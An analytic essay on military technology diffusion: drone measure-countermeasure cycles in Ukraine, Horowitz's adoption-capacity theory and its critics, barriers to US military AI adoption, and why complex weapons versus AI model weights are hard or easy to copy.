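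Ukraine had the same weakness, because its interceptors largely depend on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to fly fast enough to catch jet-powered drones. On the night before 14 October 2026, SpaceX limited moving Starshield terminals to about 160 kilometres an hour without warning Ukraine's forces, according to defence ministry sources cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors*. Musk later said he had ordered a restriction on Starlink because Ukraine was breaking its terms of service by using it for offensive strikes, but he denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield. Ukraine reported on 24 October that normal speeds had returned, according to The Indian Express's *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*.

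The measured damage was smaller than the political reaction suggested. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that the share of jet-powered drones intercepted fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent during the restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses*. The share getting through therefore rose from 23 to about 26 percent, or by about an eighth. However, eleven days is a short period, and Ukraine had other defences and backup links. On 12 November President Zelensky said that the limit was back and that some strikes had got through because the interceptors were too slow, as Digi24 reported in *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina*.

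### How a cycle works inside an army

A cycle usually begins with a report from the front. For example, a drone crew may lose its video near a certain village, or a jamming unit may pick up a signal it does not recognise. The soldiers Laichter and Moroziuk describe must identify unfamiliar signals themselves, try countermeasures and tell other units what works.

The problem then goes to a workshop or a manufacturer. Ukrainian brigades deal directly with drone makers, so an engineer may see footage of a failure soon after it happens. Software problems can be fixed quickly. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small datasets and sell them in separate modules that fit many kinds of drone. Engineers can retrain a model to recognise a new decoy without redesigning the aircraft. New hardware takes longer. One company told CSIS that fitting its guidance kit to another type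 of drone took several weeks to a month.

Mass production is often the slowest stage. The defence ministry has to approve the new part and pay for it, factories need components, and units need training. Horowitz and colleagues quote an estimate that a Ukrainian product can go from prototype to front-line deployment within weeks, but equipping a whole army takes longer. In the window model, the enemy starts to respond when the first few units use the new device, before T(scale) is over. If the response takes three months and mass production takes two, the army has only one month with the device in full supply.

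An adversary often starts developing its response from recovered wreckage. CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, but that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software, which takes much longer to reproduce as a result.

Western manufacturers were less closely involved in this cycle of adaptation. The improved JDAM took about three months to arrive. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that they had shared their findings on Excalibur with Washington and received no answer. An American defence official said fixes had sometimes come within hours or days, but gave no examples. Skydio, an American drone maker, had sent Ukraine a model built to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming, so it used fixed frequencies. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, which helped them develop a model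 that could resist jamming.

### How long the cycles take

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, estimated in the summer of 2025 that the two sides were developing new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. David Axe reported the estimate in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). It is a judgement about many kinds of device, and the dated cases suggest that it fits some kinds of change much better than others.

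| Capability | Who used it first, and when | Answer | Time to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 drones | Ukraine, February 2022 | Organised air defences | Three or four months |
| Excalibur shells | Ukraine, 2022 | Satellite jamming | Most of the fall came in early to mid-2023 |
| JDAM bombs | Ukraine, February 2023 | Satellite jamming | Weeks |
| Improved JDAM | Ukraine, May 2023 | More jamming | About two months |
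| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, 2024 | Ukrainian copies, nets | Up to about a year for copies in large numbers |
| Terminal guidance | Ukraine, in small numbers by 2024 | Decoys and camouflage | Only partial answers by mid-2026 |
| Vehicle attacks in fog | Russia, October 2025 | Thermal cameras | About two months |

Changes to frequencies, software or existing jammers can be made within the time range Bendett gives. Fielding new equipment in large numbers tends to take longer, and nobody has found a complete counter to drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. Some advantages in Ukraine therefore last longer than a few weeks.

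Russia's attacks in fog show a complete cycle of measure and countermeasure, and how much an army can gain before its opponent adapts. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which hid them from drones with ordinary cameras. In early November they broke through around Pokrovsk, a fortified city in the Donetsk region, and hastened the collapse of its defences. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras, which detect heat, to a large share of its drones. Average Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras, but exhaustion may also have slowed the offensive, as Russia's casualties were very heavy that month.

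Russia lost the advantage in about two months but kept the ground around Pokrovsk. HIMARS had given Ukraine a similar opportunity in 2022, when strikes on bridges and depots helped it retake the city of Kherson before jamming became a serious problem. So a short lead can bring lasting gains even though it does not force the enemy to accept a settlement.

Analysts' assessments of which side leads overall have also changed. In December 2025 Kirichenko published an article titled *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*. By June 2026 Horowitz and colleagues were explaining how Ukrainian drones had reversed Russia's momentum. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes a phase of the war defined less by territory than by this technological competition.

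### Drones still cause most of the casualties

Drones have become more important despite all these countermeasures. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the front-line zone to them, and Molloy puts the share at about 80 percent. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

A weapon that usually fails can still do this much damage if it is cheap enough. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. If even 10 percent had succeeded, that would have been 20,000 successful missions a month. Better jamming might halve that number, but Ukraine could restore it by sending twice as many drones, which would cost more.

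The countermeasures removed mainly one side's advantage over the other. Each army's drones now threaten anything that moves within many kilometres of the front, so both must disperse their troops, hide their vehicles and bring up supplies in small loads. Neither can easily exploit a breakthrough. A state that ignored drones because its rival had learned to jam them would be at a serious disadvantage.

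### Would other wars adapt as quickly?

The speed of adaptation in Ukraine may depend on conditions that many wars lack. The fighting has lasted for years, and for much of that time the front has moved slowly, so the same units could observe each other's methods and respond. Russia and Ukraine both have capable engineers and large drone industries, and can buy parts from China. Ukraine is much smaller, but foreign money and weapons have helped it keep fighting. Survival is also a strong incentive, and Axe doubts that American or European forces could match the pace unless they were in a major war themselves. He puts the American development cycle at three or four years.

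The TB2 had faced a weaker opponent than Russia in the autumn of 2020, when Azerbaijan used it and Israeli-made attack drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Armenian side had mostly older air defences, little effective jamming and no time to improve either. The war ended after 44 days with large Azerbaijani gains. Russia later needed perhaps three or four months to drive the TB2 from the front in Ukraine, so even a rival with Russia's resources might not have adapted before such a short war ended.

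## What decides which states can adopt an innovation

Many states would have struggled to copy new drones as quickly as Russia and Ukraine did. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that an armed force can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has enough money and can change how it recruits, trains or operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

The theory is about ways of fighting more than inventions. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia first worked out how to combine them to send armies quickly into battle, and other militaries then reorganised to do the same.

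According to *Book Review*, a critique in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz dates the start of an innovation's spread from its "demonstration point", the first use that makes its full potential reasonably clear to other states. This was Hiroshima for the atomic bomb and arguably Königgrätz for Prussia's needle gun. Other states then try to adopt or counter the innovation, or they protect themselves through alliances or neutrality.

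### How Horowitz measures money and flexibility

Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost of each unit, such as one ship or one bomb. Horowitz counts an innovation as less financially intensive if it also has civilian uses, because companies then have their own reasons to develop it.

Organizational capital is harder to measure, so Horowitz uses three indicators:

- **Critical task focus** is how broadly a military defines its job, which he judges from internal documents. In Vietnam the US Army treated overwhelming firepower almost as its purpose and measured success in enemy bodies, which made it harder to take up counterinsurgency.
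- **Experimentation** is how much a military spends on trying out new methods, which he takes from budgets.
- **Organisational age** is the number of years since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. Horowitz expects older organisations to have more people who can block a change and more careers that depend on the old methods.

He estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first adopter had. This could overstate the requirement, since the first adopter may have had more than it needed.

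If F is financial capacity and O is organizational capital, a state adopts successfully only when

F(state) ≥ F(innovation) and O(state) ≥ O(innovation)

Extra money does not make up for a shortage of organizational capital. A rich military can therefore buy all the equipment and still fail.

Saying that a military adopted an innovation because it was flexible is circular if the only evidence of its flexibility is that it adopted the innovation. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring organizational capital before the innovation appears, but his indicators can give odd results. For example, he counts a military's age from the country's last regime change or major defeat. China's last regime change was in 1949, so if Vietnam counts as a major American defeat, the US military is younger than China's.

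### The four combinations

Horowitz's main predictions are that expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, that cheap ones threaten the leading states, and that innovations requiring more reorganisation give the first adopter a longer lead. Some entries in this table, including the whole last row, are deductions from those predictions.

| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Speed of spread | Likely adopters | Effect on the balance of power | Horowitz's case |
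|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest | A few rich, flexible states | A long lead for whoever masters it, and a risk of decline for a major power that cannot | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Slow, limited by cost | Rich states | A wider gap between major powers and the rest | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Quick among flexible organisations, slow among rigid ones | New or adaptable forces, even poor ones | A threat to established powers | Suicide terrorism |
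| Low | Low | Fastest | Almost anyone who wants it | A brief lead for the first adopter and less advantage for rich states | None |

His fourth case, the battlefleets of the early 20th century, falls in the middle on both measures.

### Battleships and aircraft carriers

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and carried far more heavy guns. It gave Britain a lead in the new type of ship, but it also reduced the value of all older battleships, of which Britain had the most. Chavez's review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power* reports Horowitz's conclusion that this helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after a period of inferiority. They had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon. Germany had narrowed the gap by the time war began in 1914, but it still had fewer dreadnoughts than Britain.

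Britain also invented the aircraft carrier, with HMS Furious in 1918, but its rivals made better use of it. The Royal Navy was the best at fighting with battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies, which had the whole Pacific to cross and less invested in the battleship, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack by itself. This use of carriers changed naval warfare in the Second World War, and the Royal Navy fell behind.

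Even after everyone knew the best way to use a carrier, few navies could do it. A crew must run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz wrote that China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only just becoming competent.

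The carrier is weaker evidence for lasting leads than it first appears, because other navies turned to counters instead of copying it. Horowitz, as quoted by Chavez, found that submarines and anti-ship missiles had become a "vastly more preferred strategy" than acquiring carriers. Adoption-capacity theory mainly helps to estimate T(copy), the copying time in the window model. When copying is very slow, rivals have more reason to look for a counter, which may arrive sooner than a copy would.

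*Book Review* also objects that Horowitz's standard for carrier adoption is too strict, so that a French carrier such as the Charles de Gaulle seems to count as a failure. Measuring adoption on a scale would be fairer than a yes-or-no test. Treating partial copies as failures may make the leader's advantage look more complete than it was.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. A state can also build up a nuclear programme gradually, whereas a partly built aircraft carrier is of no use. Horowitz argues that cost kept the number of nuclear states low and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. He expects the cost to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience.

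North Korea got the bomb despite having one of the poorest economies in the world, while South Korea, which was far richer, gave up its programme and relied on American protection. *Book Review* takes this as evidence that demand matters as much as capacity. States spend about 1 to 10 percent of national income on their armed forces, and a state that feels threatened can move towards the top of that range. Horowitz accepts that threats and alliances influence the choice to adopt, but does not explain how much of its wealth a state will commit. A leading state that relies on high costs to keep rivals from adopting its technology should therefore consider how badly they want it as well as how rich they are.

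### Suicide terrorism

The last case concerns armed groups rather than states. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* treats suicide bombing as an innovation that is cheap but hard for an organisation to adopt. Its author, Horowitz, cites an estimate of $150 for the materials, but a group has to change its recruitment and training, and it may lose experienced members in the attacks. He regards Hezbollah's campaign in Lebanon, especially the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, as the demonstration of the method.

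Among the leading older groups, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, and the Palestine Liberation Organization did so only during the uprising that began in 2000. Al Qaeda was much younger and had no settled way of operating. It had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on two American embassies in East Africa, despite the religious differences between the groups. This supports Horowitz's point that adoption may need practical knowledge that money cannot easily replace.

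Terrorist groups are also numerous enough for a statistical test, unlike navies with aircraft carriers. Horowitz compared 233 groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide attacks, and found that groups founded more recently were more likely to have adopted them.

### The dispute over organisational age

Gilli and Gilli re-examined this test in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. They first object that the business research Horowitz draws on, especially Clayton Christensen's work on "disruptive" innovations, finds that large firms struggle with radical change, whatever their age. Some young firms fail to adapt and some old ones succeed.

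They also object to how Horowitz calculated age. He subtracted a group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had broken up long before. Two groups that each lasted a single year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, would have ages of 23 and 1. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have used suicide bombing because it was already famous when they formed, not because they were more flexible.

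*Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) quotes Horowitz's reply at length. Horowitz says that adoption depends on whether a group formed before or after the innovation first appeared, so groups with established methods by 1981 should have found it harder to adopt. He adds that his theory draws on a wider body of business research than Christensen's and gives no reason to expect size to have an effect. He also ran new tests that accounted for when each group stopped operating and excluded those that had ended before 1987.

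Gilli and Gilli reply that a group's founding date still doesn't separate its flexibility from its exposure to suicide attacks. A group that existed from 1977 to 1987 saw very few such attacks, while one that existed from 1987 to 1997 saw the campaigns of Hamas and the Tamil Tigers. The later group had more chance to imitate them, even if it was no more flexible.

Gilli and Gilli argue instead that groups adopt suicide attacks when they face a strong army. They measure an army's strength by its number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. When they include this measure, Horowitz's age variable is no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objects that most suicide attacks hit stationary targets, that the number of armoured vehicles does not directly measure how well such targets are defended, and that the data end in 2001. Gilli and Gilli accept that the measure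 is imperfect, but reply that about 77 percent of the attacks were against military, police or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

Gilli and Gilli have the better argument about how to measure age. However, their own preferred measure does not support the idea that organisational rigidity hinders adoption either, since larger groups were sometimes more likely to adopt and sometimes no different. They still believe that organisational obstacles slow many military innovations, including drone warfare, but they reject the claim that the terrorism data prove it. Without those data, the theory rests mainly on naval and nuclear cases, which let historians see how armed forces changed but are too few for statistical analysis.

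### What the theory implies for narrow AI

AI is unusual in that the first developer pays most of the cost. Developing an advanced algorithm can take a great deal of computing hardware, but running the finished program takes much less, so a state that obtains the trained program can avoid much of the expense.

Horowitz's 2018 article describes two possible futures. In one, military AI depends on the same technology as commercial products. Companies then spread the technology themselves, and firms in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore can lead or follow quickly. Horowitz compares this to the industrial competition over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century, in which many countries took part. First movers would gain little lasting advantage in quality, and armed forces might compete more on numbers.

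In the other future, the most important systems come from research that only militaries do. His main example is battle-management software, which would coordinate a large operation at machine speed and has no close civilian equivalent. A rival would have to steal it, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or imitate what it could observe, and the complexity of such systems would slow the rival down. Advantages would therefore last longer, and competition would be mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

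In his later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects both kinds of AI to exist, with commercially based uses much more common. He adds that just knowing a rival has built an algorithm for some task helps others build their own. This weakens even a secret military lead, because using the system reveals that the task is possible.

The organisational requirement varies just as much. Software that helps analysts find objects in drone video lets them do their existing job faster. Replacing some crewed fighters with swarms, each overseen by one pilot, would change what an air force buys and which officers it promotes. Horowitz expects militaries to adopt the first kind of AI more easily, and he thinks the leading military faces the greatest risk from the second. He cites as an early warning the US Navy's decision to buy a refuelling drone that supports crewed aircraft instead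 of an armed drone based on the experimental X-47B.

### The American military as a test

The United States provides a partial test of these predictions, since its forces have adopted some kinds of AI much faster than others. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on interviews and his own service as an Army aviation officer. According to an official he cites, image recognition raised the number of targets that Project Maven, the American targeting programme, could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, a commercial language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed, not how many of the targets were correct, but they fit Horowitz's expectation that a military can quickly adopt commercial AI that speeds up an existing job.

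Autonomous drones have spread much more slowly. Steckler identifies eight barriers to their spread and considers how a total war against an equal opponent would affect each one.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
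| Culture | The Army used drones mainly as helpers for helicopters | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one small attack drone | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress has blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone for over a decade | One of the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but still a shortage of some parts |
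| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum of safety |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen | Still slow and complex |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | Some steps faster, but commanders would still approve attacks |

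The cultural barrier closely resembles the Royal Navy's trouble with carriers. In Iraq in 2006, teams of drones and Apache helicopters raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the colonel who commanded the brigade. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow drones in the same units, but it treated the Shadow as an extra sensor for the helicopter pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle, and some units deployed without theirs. The Army kept the arrangement until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the arrangement.

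The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2023, was supposed to avoid such delays. It aimed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, small one-way attack drones that cost around $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had no budget line of its own and took its money from the armed services, which then insisted on their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. The Pentagon also gave units no new doctrine for using the drones.

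American military spending reached about $1 trillion in 2026, so a general lack of money can hardly explain the shortfall. Some of the causes fit Horowitz's theory well. Others, such as the shortage of American drone parts, fit less well, because a rich state can pay for a factory but still has to wait for it to start producing. Perhaps financial capacity in the theory should include what a country's industry can make in the time available.

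The programme for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, did better. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The company had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed, so the leading military copied a much weaker one. The Pentagon can therefore move quickly with a simple weapon, but we can't tell from one success whether it could reorganise around millions of drones.

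Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also blames institutions for American slowness. Western programmes usually take 5 to 10 years to turn an idea into a deployed weapon, he writes, while the Russian makers of the Lancet attack drone respond to operators' complaints within weeks. But Russia is fighting a major war and the United States is not, and wartime pressure could account for much of the difference that Ruzic attributes to procurement models. Ukraine needed one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and has since done it in as little as two weeks. Ruzic also thinks China combines Western technology with Russian speed, but he infers this from exercises, policy documents and military writings because outsiders can see little of how its institutions work.

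### Slow adoption also delays the leader

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls it the "innovation fallacy" to judge a state's power by what it invents. As Steckler describes Ding's argument, a state gains a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology, not just inventing it. Steckler applies this to the spread of AI within one country's forces, whereas Horowitz mainly studies how innovations spread between countries. Britain's aircraft carriers illustrate Ding's argument well, since the Royal Navy had carriers first but its rivals made better use of them.

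Ding's point changes what a demanding innovation means for the leader. It is tempting to think that an advantage lasts longer if the capability is hard to adopt, because rivals will need years to reorganise. But the leader has to reorganise too. In the terms of the window model, the time it has with the capability in full use is

T(notice) + min[T(counter), T(copy), T(bypass)] − T(scale)

Suppose a rival needs 2 months to notice a new drone system, then 12 to counter it or 18 to copy it, and has no quicker way to bypass it. If the leader needs 6 months to equip its forces, it has 8 months at full strength before the counter arrives. Now suppose that any military adopting the system must also spend 6 months retraining. Copying then takes 24 months and the leader's own preparation takes 12, but the counter still takes 12, so the leader has only 2 months at full strength.

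If the rival could only copy, the retraining would make no difference to the leader's 14 months, because it would delay both sides equally. So a difficult reorganisation helps the leader only if the leader can finish it faster than the rival and the rival has no quicker counter. Horowitz's evidence gives leading militaries little reason to expect to reorganise faster, since they have the most invested in older methods. This also supports the sceptic's case, because some leads in AI may end before the leaders have made full use of them.

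The leader can improve its chances by reorganising before it reveals the capability, much as Prussia did with the needle gun. But it would have to do this in peacetime, when Steckler thinks the barriers to change are highest. Even a limited war may not lower them enough. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and he writes that hundreds of people died because of delays of several years.

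## Why complex weapons are hard to copy and whether AI is

Horowitz's theory treats hardware mostly as a question of money. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) disputes this. It quotes Horowitz and Emily Goldman among the scholars who think military hardware is fairly easy to copy, and argues that this was true of battleships but is no longer true of the most advanced weapons. If this is right, T(copy) in the window model has grown from a few years to decades for some weapons, even for a rich rival with excellent spies.

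### How complexity makes copying harder

A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part can cause problems in another. A good part may corrode, for instance, because of the metal next to it. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so the number of problems is far smaller, but it can still grow much faster than the number of parts.

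Software adds problems that nobody can find by taking apart a captured aircraft. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter had 1.7 million and the newer F-35 had 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects for its makers to find and fix.

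Engineers solve such problems by testing and adjusting, which gives them tacit knowledge, the kind people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. This knowledge is also spread across teams. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could supply only a small part of what a rival needs. A country can even lose its own tacit knowledge. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million.

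Stolen plans therefore save less work than they once did. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that such plans may be out of date, may omit how the parts fit together, or may contain instructions an outsider can't understand. The thief also needs the laboratories, machine tools, skilled workers and experience to use what it has stolen, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. In their example, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them. Moscow later secretly bought such machines from a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan, so this kind of obstacle can disappear once someone sells the missing tool.

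### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy the best weapon of the day. When HMS Dreadnought appeared in 1906, Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade. Its navy had known about the idea of a battleship with only big guns since 1903, but Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. He even obstructed German research on turbines, which powered the new ship.

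Germany still copied the Dreadnought within three to five years. By 1910–11 its companies could build modern turbines without foreign partners. Krupp, its leading steelmaker, made 6-inch armour about as effective as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets.

China had much more help in trying to match the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth-fighter designs. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western companies and bought foreign engines to study. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22, partly because the small wings near its nose make it easier for radar to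 detect from the front.

China had the most difficulty with engines. It spent about $22 billion on an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 one of the engines intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. Chinese engines in a copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for the original.

Gilli and Gilli are less convincing when they argue that imitation saved China little. They estimate a saving of 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, but the prices they quote ($100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent. Copying should also save money mainly on research, and the price of one aircraft may not reflect that saving. They add that both programmes took about twenty years. But in the late 1990s China had only made combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from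 the 1950s and 1960s, while American engineers had already built stealth aircraft. If China had so much more to learn and took the same time, foreign technology probably helped it a good deal.

The two cases differ in industrial strength as well as in the complexity of the weapon. Germany in 1906 had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world, while Chinese industry in the 1990s had no comparable strengths in aviation. Japan makes a fairer comparison because it tried to copy foreign weapons in both periods. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-made warships, and by 1912–13 it had two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. Japan led the world in much high technology and had American help when it developed the F-2 fighter in the 1980s and 1990s, but the plane was no better than the American F-16C and cost at least twice as much to make.

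### Objections to the comparison

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the American political scientist Robert Farley questions the choice of the Dreadnought and stealth as comparable cases. The Dreadnought combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had the idea for such a ship first but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided munitions are a better modern parallel, since they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth.

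In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time, and that growing complexity matters more than the type of innovation. This is a reasonable defence of their history, but Farley's distinction is still useful for AI because many military AI systems combine parts that are already on sale.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in *International Security* that includes Gilli and Gilli's reply. In Penn Today's *China's beating the U.S. to market on combat drones*, Horowitz commented on Chinese copies of American drones and warned that American technical leadership "is not inevitable". Gilli and Gilli would accept that, because they claim only that China cannot catch up at a fraction of the original cost and time, not that it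 is bound to fail.

Gilli and Gilli also limit the claim in a paper for the NATO Defense College, writing that imitation is especially demanding for ships and aircraft meant to face capable opponents. Cheap drones show why the limit matters. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He was right that basic countermeasures could defeat the drones of that time, as Russia later showed against the TB2, but he did not foresee how quickly two armies could build millions of simpler ones.

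### What China has achieved by 2026

The evidence in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* ends soon after the J-20 entered service, and later assessments rate imitation as more effective. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to foreign technology, although it says advanced technologies remain difficult to copy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) calls China a successful "fast follower" that now leads in several technologies. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, says in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) that espionage made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

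Chinese engines seem to have improved too. Footage from 2023 shows a J-20 flying with what appear to be two WS-15s, the more powerful engine originally intended for it. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft flew in public view, and neither looks like a copy of the F-22. But there is little public evidence of how well any of these aircraft work. China does not publish how long its engines last or how visible its fighters are to radar, and no J-20 is known to have fought an F-22.

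The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it. It opens with Pakistan's claimed victories over Indian aircraft in May 2025, when Pakistan flew Chinese-built J-10 fighters. The J-10 is not a stealth aircraft, so the fighting tested Chinese missiles and radar more than China's ability to match the F-22.

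T(copy) for the F-22 was therefore 12 years if China needed only a rougher aircraft, and probably at least 20 if it needed an equal one.

As with aircraft carriers, a rival that is slow to copy a weapon can try to counter it instead. RUSI's *Winning Without Technological Advantage* recommends working out how an enemy's system produces its advantage and investing narrowly in ways to disrupt that. China has spent heavily on air defences against stealth aircraft as well as on its own stealth fighters. Such defences can stop an enemy from using its aircraft well, but they do not give the defender an air force. Mauro Gilli makes a good case that counters are not enough, arguing that China would not be buying fighters, submarines and aircraft carriers if it believed that missiles alone would do.

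Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis suggesting that China may also be copying the wrong thing. According to the analysis, Chinese experts credit American success to advanced technology, but that success depended mainly on combining stealth with everything else in an air campaign. The Air Force has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the difficulty of combining many parts is just as relevant to AI.

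### Which parts of a military AI system copy like a file

Gilli and Gilli expected AI to make weapons even harder to copy, because greater autonomy requires more software and adds complexity. They also doubted that AI could replace the judgement of experienced engineers, but they were writing before language models could produce much working software. Their prediction about copying is plausible for a stealth drone that must get through strong air defences, but other military AI systems contain layers that a rival could obtain within hours.

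The easiest layer to copy is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can move in about four and a half hours. This is much less data than Chinese hackers reached at the Pentagon, but it is more useful to a thief. China still had to learn to build the aircraft in the plans it stole, whereas stolen weights run on suitable chips even if the thief doesn't know how to train such a model. The thief will need some of that knowledge later, when the enemy changes its camouflage and the model needs retraining.

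Training data are also files, so a rival can steal them, but collecting them is harder. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, consider the shortage of good data a fundamental limitation in warfare, since the internet has plenty of text and computer code but few carefully labelled records of combat. An army that has been fighting for two years may have footage that a rival at peace cannot quickly produce.

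Advanced chips, like jet engines, are hard to copy because only a few companies can make them and a stolen design is of little use without the factories. But a state that cannot make chips can often buy them. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Matt Brazil, 2025) describes how China gets around American controls through smuggling and false statements about the end user. Better methods can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2025. A rival that only runs finished models needs far fewer.

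Sensors and weapons vary the most in how hard they are to copy. Anyone can buy an ordinary drone camera, but a radar satellite or a stealth aircraft is hard to copy for all the reasons that Gilli and Gilli describe. A copy can also look much better than it is. Iran claimed to have reverse-engineered an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed on its territory, but the model it displayed had no landing gear.

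The slowest layer is usually integration, which means connecting sensors, software, weapons and commanders, and training people to use the combined system. This requires organizational capital and a lot of tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli point out that a network performs only as well as its weakest node, so an excellent drone adds little if its pictures reach the artillery an hour late.

### The case for analytic superiority

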